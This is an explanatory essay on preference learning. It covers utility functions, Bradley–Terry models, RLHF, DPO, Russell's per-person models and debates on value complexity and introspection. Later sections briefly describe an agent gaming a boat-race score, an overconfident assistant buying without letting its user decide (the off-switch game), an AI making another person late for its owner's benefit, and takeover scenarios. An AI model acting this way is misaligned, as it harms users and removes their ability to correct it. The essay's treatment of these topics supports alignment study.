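# Why human preferences are complex and varied, and what that requires of preference learning

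## What a preference is and how a machine can learn one

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose, say and do. Streaming services use it to pick the next film to recommend, and AI companies use it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on the judgements of human evaluators. One of its roles is to find out what matters to people in general, how these considerations combine, and how they show in people's choices. The other is to find out what a particular person wants at a particular time and place. Both roles use a few ideas from philosophy, economics and statistics, which are simple enough to explain with the example of an office lunch. Ana eats in a canteen that sells curry, soup and sandwiches.

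### Rankings and utility functions

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and compares options. "Ana prefers curry to soup" expresses a preference, unlike "Curry is good." Ana may like the soup better for its price and the curry better for its taste. Her preference here means the ranking she reaches after weighing price, taste and whatever else she cares about.

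Theorists usually assume that a ranking has two properties. Completeness means that, for any two options, Ana ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if she ranks curry at least as high as soup, and soup at least as high as a sandwich, she ranks curry at least as high as a sandwich. Completeness is easy to accept for three lunches, but harder when the options have little in common. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

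The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Ana prefers curry to soup, soup to a sandwich, and a sandwich to curry, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with curry and pays to swap it for a sandwich, then the sandwich for soup, then the soup for curry. She is back where she started, but thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes she will keep paying however much she has lost, and a real person would probably notice by the second round. Still, people can naturally form cyclic preferences. Ana might choose between curry and soup on taste, between soup and a sandwich on warmth, and between a sandwich and curry on price.

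If Ana's ranking is complete and transitive, she can line the lunches up from worst to best and number them. A utility function gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. For any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Ana prefers curry to soup and soup to a sandwich, so the numbers could be 2, 1 and 0. They could also be 100, 1 and 0, because so far only their order has meaning.

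Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure how far apart options are in value. If Ana is indifferent between soup for certain and a coin toss between curry and a sandwich, soup is halfway between the other two, and 2, 1 and 0 now describe distances as well as order. If she were indifferent only when the chance of curry was three in four, soup would be three quarters of the way from the sandwich to curry. This assumes that she values a gamble at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, so 20, 15 and 10 would describe the coin-toss case as well as 2, 1 and 0.

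The numbers also can't be used to compare people. Ana's colleague Ben might rank the lunches as she does and accept all the same gambles, yet find every lunch tolerable, while Ana loves curry and hates sandwiches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, without further assumptions, we can't tell from their utility functions who would gain more from the last curry.

### What people say, what they choose and what they would want if they knew more

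Different ways of finding Ana's ranking can give different results. If she ticks soup on a canteen survey, soup is her stated preference. If the till records show her buying curry four days out of five, curry is her revealed preference, the one an observer infers from her choices. Suppose the cook fries the curry in peanut oil, which gives Ana headaches that she blames on the office lighting. She would take the soup if she knew the cause, so soup is her informed preference. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences* uses "idealized" for preferences that people would hold with perfect information and judgment.

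Some economists have defined preference as nothing more than choice. Under that definition, preferences are always complete, since people always end up choosing something. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, cautions against this with the example of a customer who buys a bottle in a large wine shop. He has almost certainly not found his favourite, because he has not looked at every bottle. He may also have been indifferent between several bottles and picked one of them. In the same way, Ana may have bought curry because she never saw the sign for soup. Dean therefore argues that "she chose it, so she prefers it" follows from a model in which people pick the option they rank highest, and that model can be wrong. Most philosophers likewise take a preference to be a judgement that helps to explain a choice.

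Informed preferences are harder to determine than either of the others. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version requires a person to deliberate thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there seems to be no easy way to work out what she would want under those conditions from her actual preferences and circumstances. The answer is fairly obvious in the peanut oil example, but usually not when she is choosing a career.

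Ana may also want the curry only as a means to something else. If she chooses it because it keeps her comfortable through a long shift, she may well prefer soup on a half-day. Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, separates basic or intrinsic preferences from derived or instrumental ones. Here Ana's preference for a comfortable afternoon is intrinsic, and her preference for curry is instrumental. The difference matters for preference learning because an instrumental preference depends on a belief. If Ana discovers that soup with bread fills her up just as well, she may switch to soup although nothing she cares about has changed, and a system that has stored only "curry beats soup" will keep ordering curry.

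### From utilities to choices and back again

Ana buys curry on most days but not on all of them, and a strict ranking cannot produce that pattern. Statisticians deal with this by adding chance. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here u is the utility function and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When A and B have equal utility, the chance of choosing A is 50%. A utility gap of 1 in A's favor raises that chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Ana's utilities are 2 for curry, 1 for soup and 0 for a sandwich, so she takes curry over soup 73% of the time, soup over a sandwich equally often, and curry over a sandwich 88% of the time.

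One way to derive this formula is to assume that the value Ana places on each lunch shifts randomly up or down each day, because of the weather or the smell of the kitchen, and that she picks the lunch with the highest value that day. The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* show that the logistic formula follows if these shifts are independent and follow a particular lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. The formula is the same whether the shifts are passing moods or mistakes.

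Now run it backwards. Suppose nobody knows Ana's utilities and an observer has only the till records. Solving the formula for the gap gives

u(A) − u(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of occasions on which she chose A. If she took curry on 73 of 100 days when the canteen offered only curry and soup, the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If she also took soup over a sandwich on 73 days of 100, that gap is about 1 as well. The observer can then predict a choice that Ana has never faced: offered curry or a sandwich, she should take the curry about 88% of the time. If the true figure turned out to be 60%, no set of utilities could match all three frequencies, and the model would be wrong about Ana.

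The records determine only the differences between Ana's utilities. Utilities of 102, 101 and 100 predict the same choices as 2, 1 and 0, because the formula uses only the difference between two utilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make the general point in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score leaves all the differences unchanged. So these choices can't show whether Ana loves all three lunches or strongly dislikes them all. If the canteen had only offered her choices between two curries or between two soups, the records could not even show whether she prefers curry to soup, because an analyst could raise or lower all the soup scores by the same amount without changing any prediction about those choices.

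The size of an estimated gap also depends on how erratic the chooser is. If Ana starts choosing more haphazardly, every estimated gap shrinks, even though she may care about lunch as much as before. So the gaps from the till records might not match the ones from the coin toss.

Real data sets contain thousands of options, and people never compare most of the possible pairs, so a program can't calculate choice frequencies for every pair. Instead, it searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice adds a penalty of −ln σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected)), which is 0.31 if the chosen option scored one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. The program adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this objective recovers the true choice probabilities for the pairs people compare, provided that some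 set of scores available to the program fits them. Otherwise, the program finds the closest fit the formula allows, giving the most weight to the pairs people compared most often.

The standard extension of the model to more than two options gives each option a share of choices proportional to e^u, so the ratio between curry's share and soup's stays the same whatever else is on sale. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it can give implausible predictions. Suppose Ana likes curry and soup equally and takes each half the time. If the canteen starts serving the same soup in blue bowls as well as white ones, the formula predicts that she will choose each of the three options a third of the time. Curry's share would fall from a half to a third, although the colour of a soup bowl seems no reason to choose curry less often.

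### Three ways for a machine to learn

Inverse reinforcement learning means observing how someone acts and inferring the reward function that her behaviour is aimed at. A reward function scores what happens. ("Reward" here is the same thing as "utility" in theories of choice, as Stanford's *Human Preference Models* notes.) In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply this function, and a system learns by trial and error to act so that it scores highly. Suppose Ana walks past a sandwich shop and queues for ten minutes at a curry van. A program can take many candidate reward functions, work out how a person with each one would probably behave, and give more weight to those that predict what Ana did. A candidate that values curry far more than ten minutes would gain weight over one that values only the nearest food. But Ana may have wrongly thought the sandwich shop was closed, so the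 program also needs assumptions about her beliefs and her planning, which Evans builds into the inference. It also needs some way to exclude empty explanations, such as that Ana is indifferent between everything, since any behaviour would then be optimal.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a language model writes two answers to the same request, perhaps for a quick lunch recipe, and a rater picks the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry penalty described above, to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single number. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a further penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The method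 is appealing because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, people can tell which of two recipes is better long before they could write the better one. He also complains that one number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the rater's culture and even the design of the rating screen. The raters' verdicts are stated preferences, because raters only say which recipe is better and don't have to use it.

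Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. With the penalty for drifting in place, a formula gives the best possible language model for any reward function, and it can be inverted to find the reward function for which a given language model would be best. Under that function, an answer's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the original, plus a term that depends only on the request. That term is the same for two answers to the same request, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. If the constant is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred recipe and halved that of the rejected one, the implied reward gap is ln 4, about 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% chance of preferring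 the first. Engineers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, by making chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. *Tibbles Group Preference Learning* notes that this also removes the need for reinforcement learning, since there is no reward model to score well on.

In their standard forms, all of these methods assume that one utility function lies behind all the data. A reward model's input includes the request and the answer, but not who is judging. If half the raters want spicy recipes and half want mild ones, the comparisons split evenly, just as they would if every rater were indifferent to spice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's answers but isn't available to the learned model. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Truong,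 Haupt and Koyejo, lists differences within a population as a key limitation of the independence assumption from the canteen counter example. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes a single utility function when it pools the behaviour of many people. Even with Ana alone, its simplest versions assume that she wants the same thing on Friday as she did on Monday.

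## The thought experiment: everyone wants the same things and can say what they are

If everyone really did share one utility function, and people could also say what it was, nobody would need these methods. A designer who wanted to build a helpful machine could argue as follows:

1. Everyone has the same preferences.
2. Each person can find those preferences by reflection and state them fully and accurately.
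3. The full statement is short enough to write into a program.
4. The preferences do not change.
5. So the designer can work out what they themselves want, write it down, and give everyone a machine that aims at the right things.

Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and these preferences never change, can be known by introspection, and are short enough to write down in full. A designer could then list everyone's preferences by examining their own, and the list would stay correct.

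Economists have seriously defended something close to premises 1 and 4. In *De Gustibus non est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men." They wanted economists to explain differences in behaviour, even addiction and fashion, without supposing that tastes differ or change. If Ben takes the night bus and Ana takes the train, an economist of this school would first check whether Ben earns less. That might well explain the difference, but it wouldn't save the designer much work, because a machine that books trips for both of them would still have to find out that Ben is short of money.

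### Planning trips in four different worlds

Suppose Ana has to get to a conference, and an assistant program is choosing her trip. It adds up price in euros, travel time in hours, and discomfort on a scale from 0 to 10:

cost = price + h × hours + d × discomfort.

Here h is what the traveller would pay to save an hour, and d is what they would pay to avoid one point of discomfort. Utility is the negative of the cost. Ana's weights are h = 20 and d = 10, and Ben's are h = 5 and d = 5. Their colleague Carla, who bills clients by the hour, has h = 50 and d = 10.

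| Trip | Price | Hours | Discomfort | Cost to Ana | Cost to Ben | Cost to Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night bus | €40 | 9 | 8 | €300 | €125 | €570 |
| Train | €110 | 5 | 2 | €230 | €145 | €380 |
| Flight | €150 | 3 | 5 | €260 | €190 | €350 |

The train is best for Ana, the bus for Ben and the flight for Carla.

Suppose everyone has Ana's weights and knows what they are. The designer writes down 20 and 10, and the assistant is finished. It books the train for everyone, and they are all happy with that choice.

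Suppose instead that everyone has Ana's weights but nobody can state them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) argues that even people with purely common interests probably couldn't fully express their preferences about broad matters. But their choices still carry information about the weights. The train costs €70 more than the bus and saves four hours and six points of discomfort, so when Ana takes the train, she shows that those savings are worth more than €70 to her. When Ben takes the train over the flight, he shows that saving two hours isn't worth an extra €40 and three points of discomfort to him. Because they have the same weights, both choices narrow down the same two numbers. One choice from each of a million people would be as informative as a million choices from one person, and the program can stop learning once it has the weights.

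Pooling cancels out mistakes that vary at random from person to person, but not mistakes that everyone makes. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might infer that the player preferred to lose. More games with the same blunder would strengthen that inference. So even in this world, the program needs some model of how people's preferences lead to their choices.

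If people differ but can state their preferences, the designer can no longer use their own preferences as a guide to Ben's, but Ben can tell the assistant what he wants. The assistant can show every new user a form with a box for h and a box for d, so nobody has to infer anything. The designer can't finish specifying users' preferences before the product ships, because some of the information has to come from the user. Russell regards this flow of preference information to machines while they are running as the main difference between his approach to AI and the usual one.

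Suppose a designer skips the form and has the assistant use an average, and the user is equally likely to be Ben or Carla. The average cost to them is €262.50 for the train, €270 for the flight and €347.50 for the bus, so the assistant books the train, which neither of them would have chosen. If it asks first, it books the bus for Ben and the flight for Carla. The average cost falls to €237.50, a saving of €25 a trip. Russell points out that averaging over the possible objectives works only when nobody can find out more about the true one.

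In the last world, people differ and can't state their weights, so the assistant has to infer them from each person's choices. Most people book only a few trips a year, far too few for a program to work out from scratch which of a trip's hundreds of features matter. But it can learn from millions of other people that price, time and discomfort matter, that hardly anyone cares about the colour of the plane, and (in this toy example) that every traveller resembles Ana, Ben or Carla. Two choices are then enough to tell which of the three a new user resembles. If she takes the train over the bus, she isn't like Ben, and if she also takes the train over the flight, she isn't like Carla, so she must be like Ana. Real choices are noisy, so each one would only shift the odds.

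Other people's choices can also show how considerations combine. Under the cost formula, an extra hour is equally bad in a good seat and a terrible one, which is probably false. Evans models preferences over combinations with standard formulas from economics, some for goods that can replace each other and some for goods that work together, such as a table and a power socket for someone who wants to write on the train.

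### Where the two roles come from

| | People can state their preferences | People can't state their preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Write the weights down once | Learn the weights once, from anyone's choices |
| Different between people | Ask each person for their weights | Learn from many people what matters and how it combines, then learn each person's weights from their own choices |

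The first role of preference learning is to find out what human preferences are like in general. It becomes necessary as we move from left to right in the table, because designers can't get a full and accurate answer by asking people, or even by asking themselves. The second role is to find out what a particular person wants. This becomes necessary as we move from top to bottom, because one person's answer may be wrong for another.

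Each role can exist without the other. If everyone had Ana's hidden weights, a program that had learned them would have nothing left to find out about Ben. If people differed but knew themselves perfectly, the program could learn everything it needed from the form. In the bottom right cell, the roles depend on each other. General knowledge makes a few choices from one person informative, and that knowledge comes from the choices of many people.

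Real people seem to belong mostly in that cell, since they want different things and often misjudge what they want. But one person's preferences can fall in every cell of the table. A designer can assume without data that airline passengers don't want to crash. Passengers differ on whether they prefer the aisle or the window, but a booking site can ask them. A sensible designer would write down or ask for preferences like these and use preference learning for the rest.

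The same table illustrates premises 3 and 4, including the requirement that the statement be short. With 100 possible prices, 20 durations and 11 levels of discomfort, there are 22,000 possible trips. If no formula summed up the designer's preferences, the program would need a ranked list of all 22,000. Adding ten yes-or-no features, such as wifi or a window, would lengthen the list to over 22 million entries. The designer might know how to compare any two trips and still never finish writing the list.

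Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a more realistic case. A chief executive asks an employee to help increase profits. She hopes he will do it without plotting to have her fired or hacking a competitor's bank account, but she can't easily list everything she hopes he won't do. She knows what she wants and would answer at once if he asked about the bank account, but there are too many such questions to cover them all. A machine would therefore have only some of her answers and would have to work out the rest, much as it would if her preferences were hidden.

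One person's preferences can change over time as much as preferences differ between people. If Ana injures her back in March, the weight she puts on comfort may change by April as much as Ben's and Carla's weights on time differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human preferences as constantly drifting with experience, so a form that Ana filled in correctly last year can be wrong today. Change also raises a question that the original argument doesn't, which is whether a machine should serve the person as she is now or as she will be. Russell asks whether it should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035, or some average of the two.

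### What it means to want the same thing

Ana and Ben board a crowded train with one free seat. Each thinks "I want to sit" and gives sitting a utility of 1 and standing a utility of 0. In one sense their preferences are identical. But Ana ranks "Ana sits and Ben stands" above "Ben sits and Ana stands", and Ben ranks them the other way round. King Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V had the same kind of conflict, because each wanted Milan for himself.

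Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, needs this distinction because he studies decisions by people who have exact copies, and exact copies can want different things. He points out that two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" have different preferences if they live in different countries. Selfish copies all want "everything to me!" and so disagree about which states of the world are better, while copies devoted to a cause that doesn't refer to them, such as increasing the number of paperclips in the world, agree.

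The thought experiment still works if "the same" means only that people would describe their wishes in the same words. The designer can write down "each passenger prefers to sit", as long as the utility function takes the passenger as an input. A program could also learn this from anyone's choices. But a machine that serves both Ana and Ben could have a full description of what each of them wants and still have no basis for choosing who gets the seat. If they both wanted it to go to whoever had been standing longest, the machine would only need to identify that person. So if the machine is to please everyone, premise 1 has to mean that people want the same states of the world, which is much less plausible than everyone wanting to sit down.

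People who want the same things can also choose differently because their beliefs differ. Critch and Krueger imagine a workshop organiser considering a beautiful, secluded venue. Some guests will come only if the workshop is there. Others would enjoy the venue just as much but wrongly believe that it is hard to reach by car. The organiser may only need to mention in the invitation that the taxi takes twenty minutes. A program that relied on the guests' first replies would record a difference in taste that did not exist.

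### What would still be hard

If all four premises were true, the designer would have a correct objective but would still have to get a machine to pursue it. Engineers train a neural network until its outputs score well, and it may have learned to score well for the wrong reason. If the train happened to be the best option for every trip in the training data, a network that had learned only "book the train" would score perfectly in training, then fail on the first route where the flight was better. Inner alignment is the task of preventing this kind of failure. Rohin Shah, who summarised Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* for the Alignment Newsletter, objects that the book gives the impression that the right objective would be enough for safety, at least with one human and one robot. He expects inner alignment and robustness to need separate work.

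This differs from a better-known kind of failure. Critch and Krueger mention a system trained to maximise its score in a boat racing game, which drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. That system did pursue its objective, but its designers had given it the wrong one. The thought experiment rules out that mistake by assumption.

The machine must also predict what its actions will lead to. Ana's train costs her €230 in the assistant's calculation, and the flight costs €260. If the train runs two hours late, its cost rises to €270, and the assistant should have booked the flight. Knowing more about Ana would not have revealed the delay. Russell's losing chess player likewise knew what counted as winning. Preference learning does little for either problem, so succeeding at it would not be enough to make a powerful system safe.

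### Russell's billions of models

Critics often ask Russell whose values he plans to put into machines. The question makes sense if he is the designer in the thought experiment, writing down one set of preferences for everyone. Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, had raised a similar worry, that no single set of values suits all times, places and peoples. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels prints Russell's reply that nobody he knows of in the field believes in such a set. Russell wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as uncertain and incomplete. In principle this could mean "billions of different predictive preference models", one for each person on Earth. He thinks this is feasible, because Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles when he wrote *Human Compatible*.

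The comparison with Facebook shows that storing billions of models is feasible, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could make them accurate. A social network collects thousands of clicks from each user and can check its predictions within seconds. People choose careers or partners only a few times, and never see how the alternatives would have turned out. A separate model of each person's preferred life, trained only on that person's choices, would have very little data, so the models would have to share most of what they contain. Russell's own account supports this. He says that a machine must allow for the actual cognitive mechanisms behind human choices, and it would be strange to learn those afresh for every person. His proposal needs both shared and individual components, although the phrase "billions of models" emphasizes the individual ones.

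Russell's theory allows for the simple world. He calls the usual way of building AI, in which people supply a fixed objective, the standard model. He considers it an extreme special case that applies only when people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly. That condition may be reasonable for a board game, but he thinks there is very little chance of meeting it in the real world.

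It can be dangerous to treat the real world as if it were the special case. Shah explains why in a summary of *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Suppose the assistant is about to buy Ana a non-refundable ticket that it estimates is equally likely to be worth €60 more to her than its price or €60 less. Buying without asking has an average gain of zero. Letting her decide raises that to €30 if she judges correctly, because she approves only the good purchase. Now suppose the designer has programmed the assistant to be certain that the ticket is worth €60 more than its price. By its calculation, asking can't improve on buying and is worse if Ana sometimes refuses by mistake, so it should go ahead without her. It would do the same if the designer had got the number wrong, and then her refusal would have been the only safeguard. Starting out uncertain doesn't fully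 protect against this, because the machine can still become confident in the wrong answer.

Even with a perfect model of every person, there would still be only one seat for Ana and Ben. Russell tells Gardels that an AI maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would follow Chinese preferences when its action affected only Chinese people and American preferences when it affected only Americans. When an action affects both, he acknowledges, there have to be tradeoffs, whoever makes the decision. But adding up utilities requires a common scale, and people's choices alone don't provide one.

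Giving each person an AI that serves only them avoids the need to add up different people's preferences, but it favours selfish people, whose AIs can use plans that a considerate person's AI would reject. In an example from Shah's summary, Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, so her AI arranges for Ivan to be even later. *Human Compatible* argues that laws probably couldn't prevent this, since a very capable system would find loopholes. Shah is more hopeful. He suggests that if everyone has such an AI, people may keep penalising each other for breaking social norms much as they do now, and that the outcome would depend on whether AI makes it easier to break the norms or to catch those who do.

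## Why people cannot write down what they want

In the thought experiment, Ana could state her travel preferences as two numbers. People who doubt that anyone could do this in real life often conflate three claims: that people care about many things, that these things interact so the value of one depends on which others are present, and that people know their own preferences poorly. Someone could be wrong about their preferences even if they cared about only two things, or describe them correctly even if they cared about a thousand. Listing many preferences takes patience, accounting for interactions takes a better formula, and asking people isn't enough if they don't know what they want.

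### A thousand desires

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, kept meeting people who thought they had found one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) he replies that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that reproduced them would be long. A mother and daughter don't derive their love for each other from some more basic value. Yudkowsky thinks that the human brain contains "a thousand shards of desire", and he doesn't expect to reduce them to a simple rule, just as he wouldn't expect to compress a large computer file to ten bits.

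One of the simple goals Yudkowsky discusses is maximising complexity. Its defender says that this would protect a mother's love, because families are complicated. Yudkowsky answers that a machine built to maximise complexity would look for something more complicated than a family. He adds that anyone who defends complexity by pointing to love evidently cares about love. Someone who valued only complexity would stop caring about a loving relationship if it became simpler.

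Yudkowsky also claims that leaving out a single value could be catastrophic even if the designer got all the others right. A machine might give people everything they want except control over their own lives, as in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands".

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, agrees that a written description would probably miss something, but doubts that the result has to be a disaster. She compares the task to describing a face. Someone who writes the description by hand may forget the nostrils. A program that has learned from photographs also makes errors, but most of what it produces still looks like a face. Grace thinks forgetting to write down "consciousness is good" is like forgetting the nostrils, and a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples would be unlikely to make that kind of mistake. She also points out that disaster stories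 tend to assume an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its first values forever. If people can keep correcting the system, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows.

Language models give her some support. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that by imitating human text, these models may learn the approximate meaning of many evaluative words, such as "helpful", without anyone having to define them. But a program that recognises ordinary photographs well can still give a very high score to a meaningless pattern. One of Grace's readers argued that the same applies to values, because a system that searches hard for whatever scores best on its model of human morality will tend to find the model's mistakes. So her comparison is more reassuring for a machine that chooses between a bus, a train and a flight than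 for one that can invent options nobody has judged.

A long list of preferences would also be misleading if its entries worked in different ways. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller imagines a working mother telling a home AI that she likes chocolate croissants, blue silk dresses, her baby being safe and going to Mass on Sundays. He argues that the AI would lose information if it stored these as likes of different strengths. People bargain freely over hotels but treat wedding vows and religious commandments as non-negotiable. They have more reason to lie about politics than about wanting a window seat, so their statements about politics deserve less trust. An AI that knows someone is an Orthodox Jew can infer a lot about their diet but little about their taste in films.

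A reader objected that a utility function can already represent any difference that affects behaviour, so labelling a preference "taboo" would add nothing. Miller agreed that the label would be pointless unless it changed how the system learns and decides, but he thinks it would. Suppose Ben keeps kosher, and the assistant has inferred from a few trips that a kosher meal is worth €50 to him. It would then book him a trip with nothing he can eat if that saved €51. More trips might raise the estimate to €200, but the assistant would still be trying to put a price on the meal. If it recognised that Ben was following a religious rule, it could ask him about exceptions instead. For example, Jewish law sets the food rules aside to save a life.

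Even a single desire can involve both wanting and liking. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, draws on research showing that these depend on distinct brain processes, so an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Someone who opens an app fifty times a day but never enjoys it wants it without liking it. Saying she "prefers the app" describes her behaviour correctly, but she might not want a machine to give her more of the same. Sotala suspects that the values that really matter to people are those that involve liking, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

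### When the value of one thing depends on another

Ana wants to write on the train, but her laptop battery is flat, so she needs both a table and a socket. Ben wants to watch films, either on a screen in the seat or over wifi on his own laptop. The table shows what each combination of features is worth to Ana and to Ben, in euros above the price of a plain seat.

| Extras | Ana: table and socket | Ben: screen and wifi |
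|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | €0 |
| Only the first | €1 | €5 |
| Only the second | €1 | €5 |
| Both | €10 | €6 |

The railway charges €4 for each extra. Ana won't buy the table or the socket alone, but she will pay €8 for both. Fixed values for each item can't explain this. If each were worth less than €4 to her, the pair would be worth less than €8, and she should refuse that too. Economists call goods like these complements. Ben would pay €4 for either extra but won't pay €8 for both, even though fixed values would make the pair worth more than €8 to him. His extras are substitutes, because once he has one he has little use for the other.

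A designer could repair the formula by adding points for having both a table and a socket, and subtracting points for having both a screen and wifi. But ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and Ana would have to say which of them matter.

People seem to grasp some of these interactions when they think about each other's choices. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum gave 480 online participants short stories about someone choosing between bundles of goods. In one, John chose a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four on the beach and two on a cruise. Participants then said whether he should next choose five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on the cruise. All 11 stories used the same sets of quantities but differed in how the goods worked together.

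For substitutes, such as two brands of cherry soda, they used the formula

u(A, B) = αA + (1 − α)B,

where A and B are the amounts of the two goods and α is a weight between 0 and 1. (This is a simpler kind of substitute than Ben's extras, because another can always adds the same amount.) For complements, such as bicycle wheels and frames, they used

u(A, B) = min(αA, (1 − α)B),

so that more of one good is useless without more of the other.

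Whether an observer can predict someone's next choice from an earlier one can depend on the formula. Suppose someone chooses 3 units of one good and 4 of another over 4 and 2. If the goods are substitutes, this shows only that α is below 2/3. The observer can't predict whether she would choose 5 and 5 or 8 and 2, because she would prefer 5 and 5 if α is below 1/2 but 8 and 2 if α is between 1/2 and 2/3. If the goods are complements, her first choice shows that α is above 0.4, and she would prefer 5 and 5 for every such value.

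The matching formula fitted participants' answers best in all four stories about substitutes and three of the four about complements. A third formula covered goods like John's beach and cruise days, which work best in a certain ratio but remain useful in others. Participants mostly treated these like substitutes. Simple rules, such as picking the bundle with more of the favourite good, also predicted many of the answers well, although the formulas better captured how strongly people leaned towards one option. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people notice complements, but weaker evidence that they calculate anything like a utility. Participants also knew beforehand that a bicycle needs two wheels, which a program that sees only purchases would have to learn.

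### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about whether people know the reasons for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

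In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

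Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain their choices are usually guessing, using the same ideas about cause and effect as everyone else. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows varied five details in a long job application, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Women read the application, rated the applicant, and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other participants, who had not read the application, guessed the effects from a summary. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses were about as accurate. A machine that asked these women why they liked someone would mostly have learned what people in general think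 makes a person likeable.

Wrong reasons are a problem for a preference learner because it uses reasons to predict new choices. If Ana says she took the train for comfort, but she took it because it was last on the screen, an assistant that relies on her explanation may start paying extra for first class.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They also admitted that the shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. Critics later reanalysed the job application data with other statistical tests and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study confuses awareness of a decision with knowledge of its causes. A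 shopper may be right that she judged the last pair to be finer, but not know that its position made it seem finer. That would be a good defence of introspection, but the assistant would still need to know about the position to predict her next choice.

The best recent evidence is more favorable to self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes. In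 the other two studies, observers saw someone else's choices and could earn money by describing that person's weights accurately, but they did worse than the people who had made the choices. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know no more about their own choices than an outsider does.

A form with a box for each weight might therefore work quite well for people looking for a home. But the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the researchers had already listed the attributes for them. The shoppers in 1977 might also have done well on a test that asked about weave and sheerness but not about position on the table. Around half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Participants were also worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. About a third got this fully right for homes,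 and just under half did for films.

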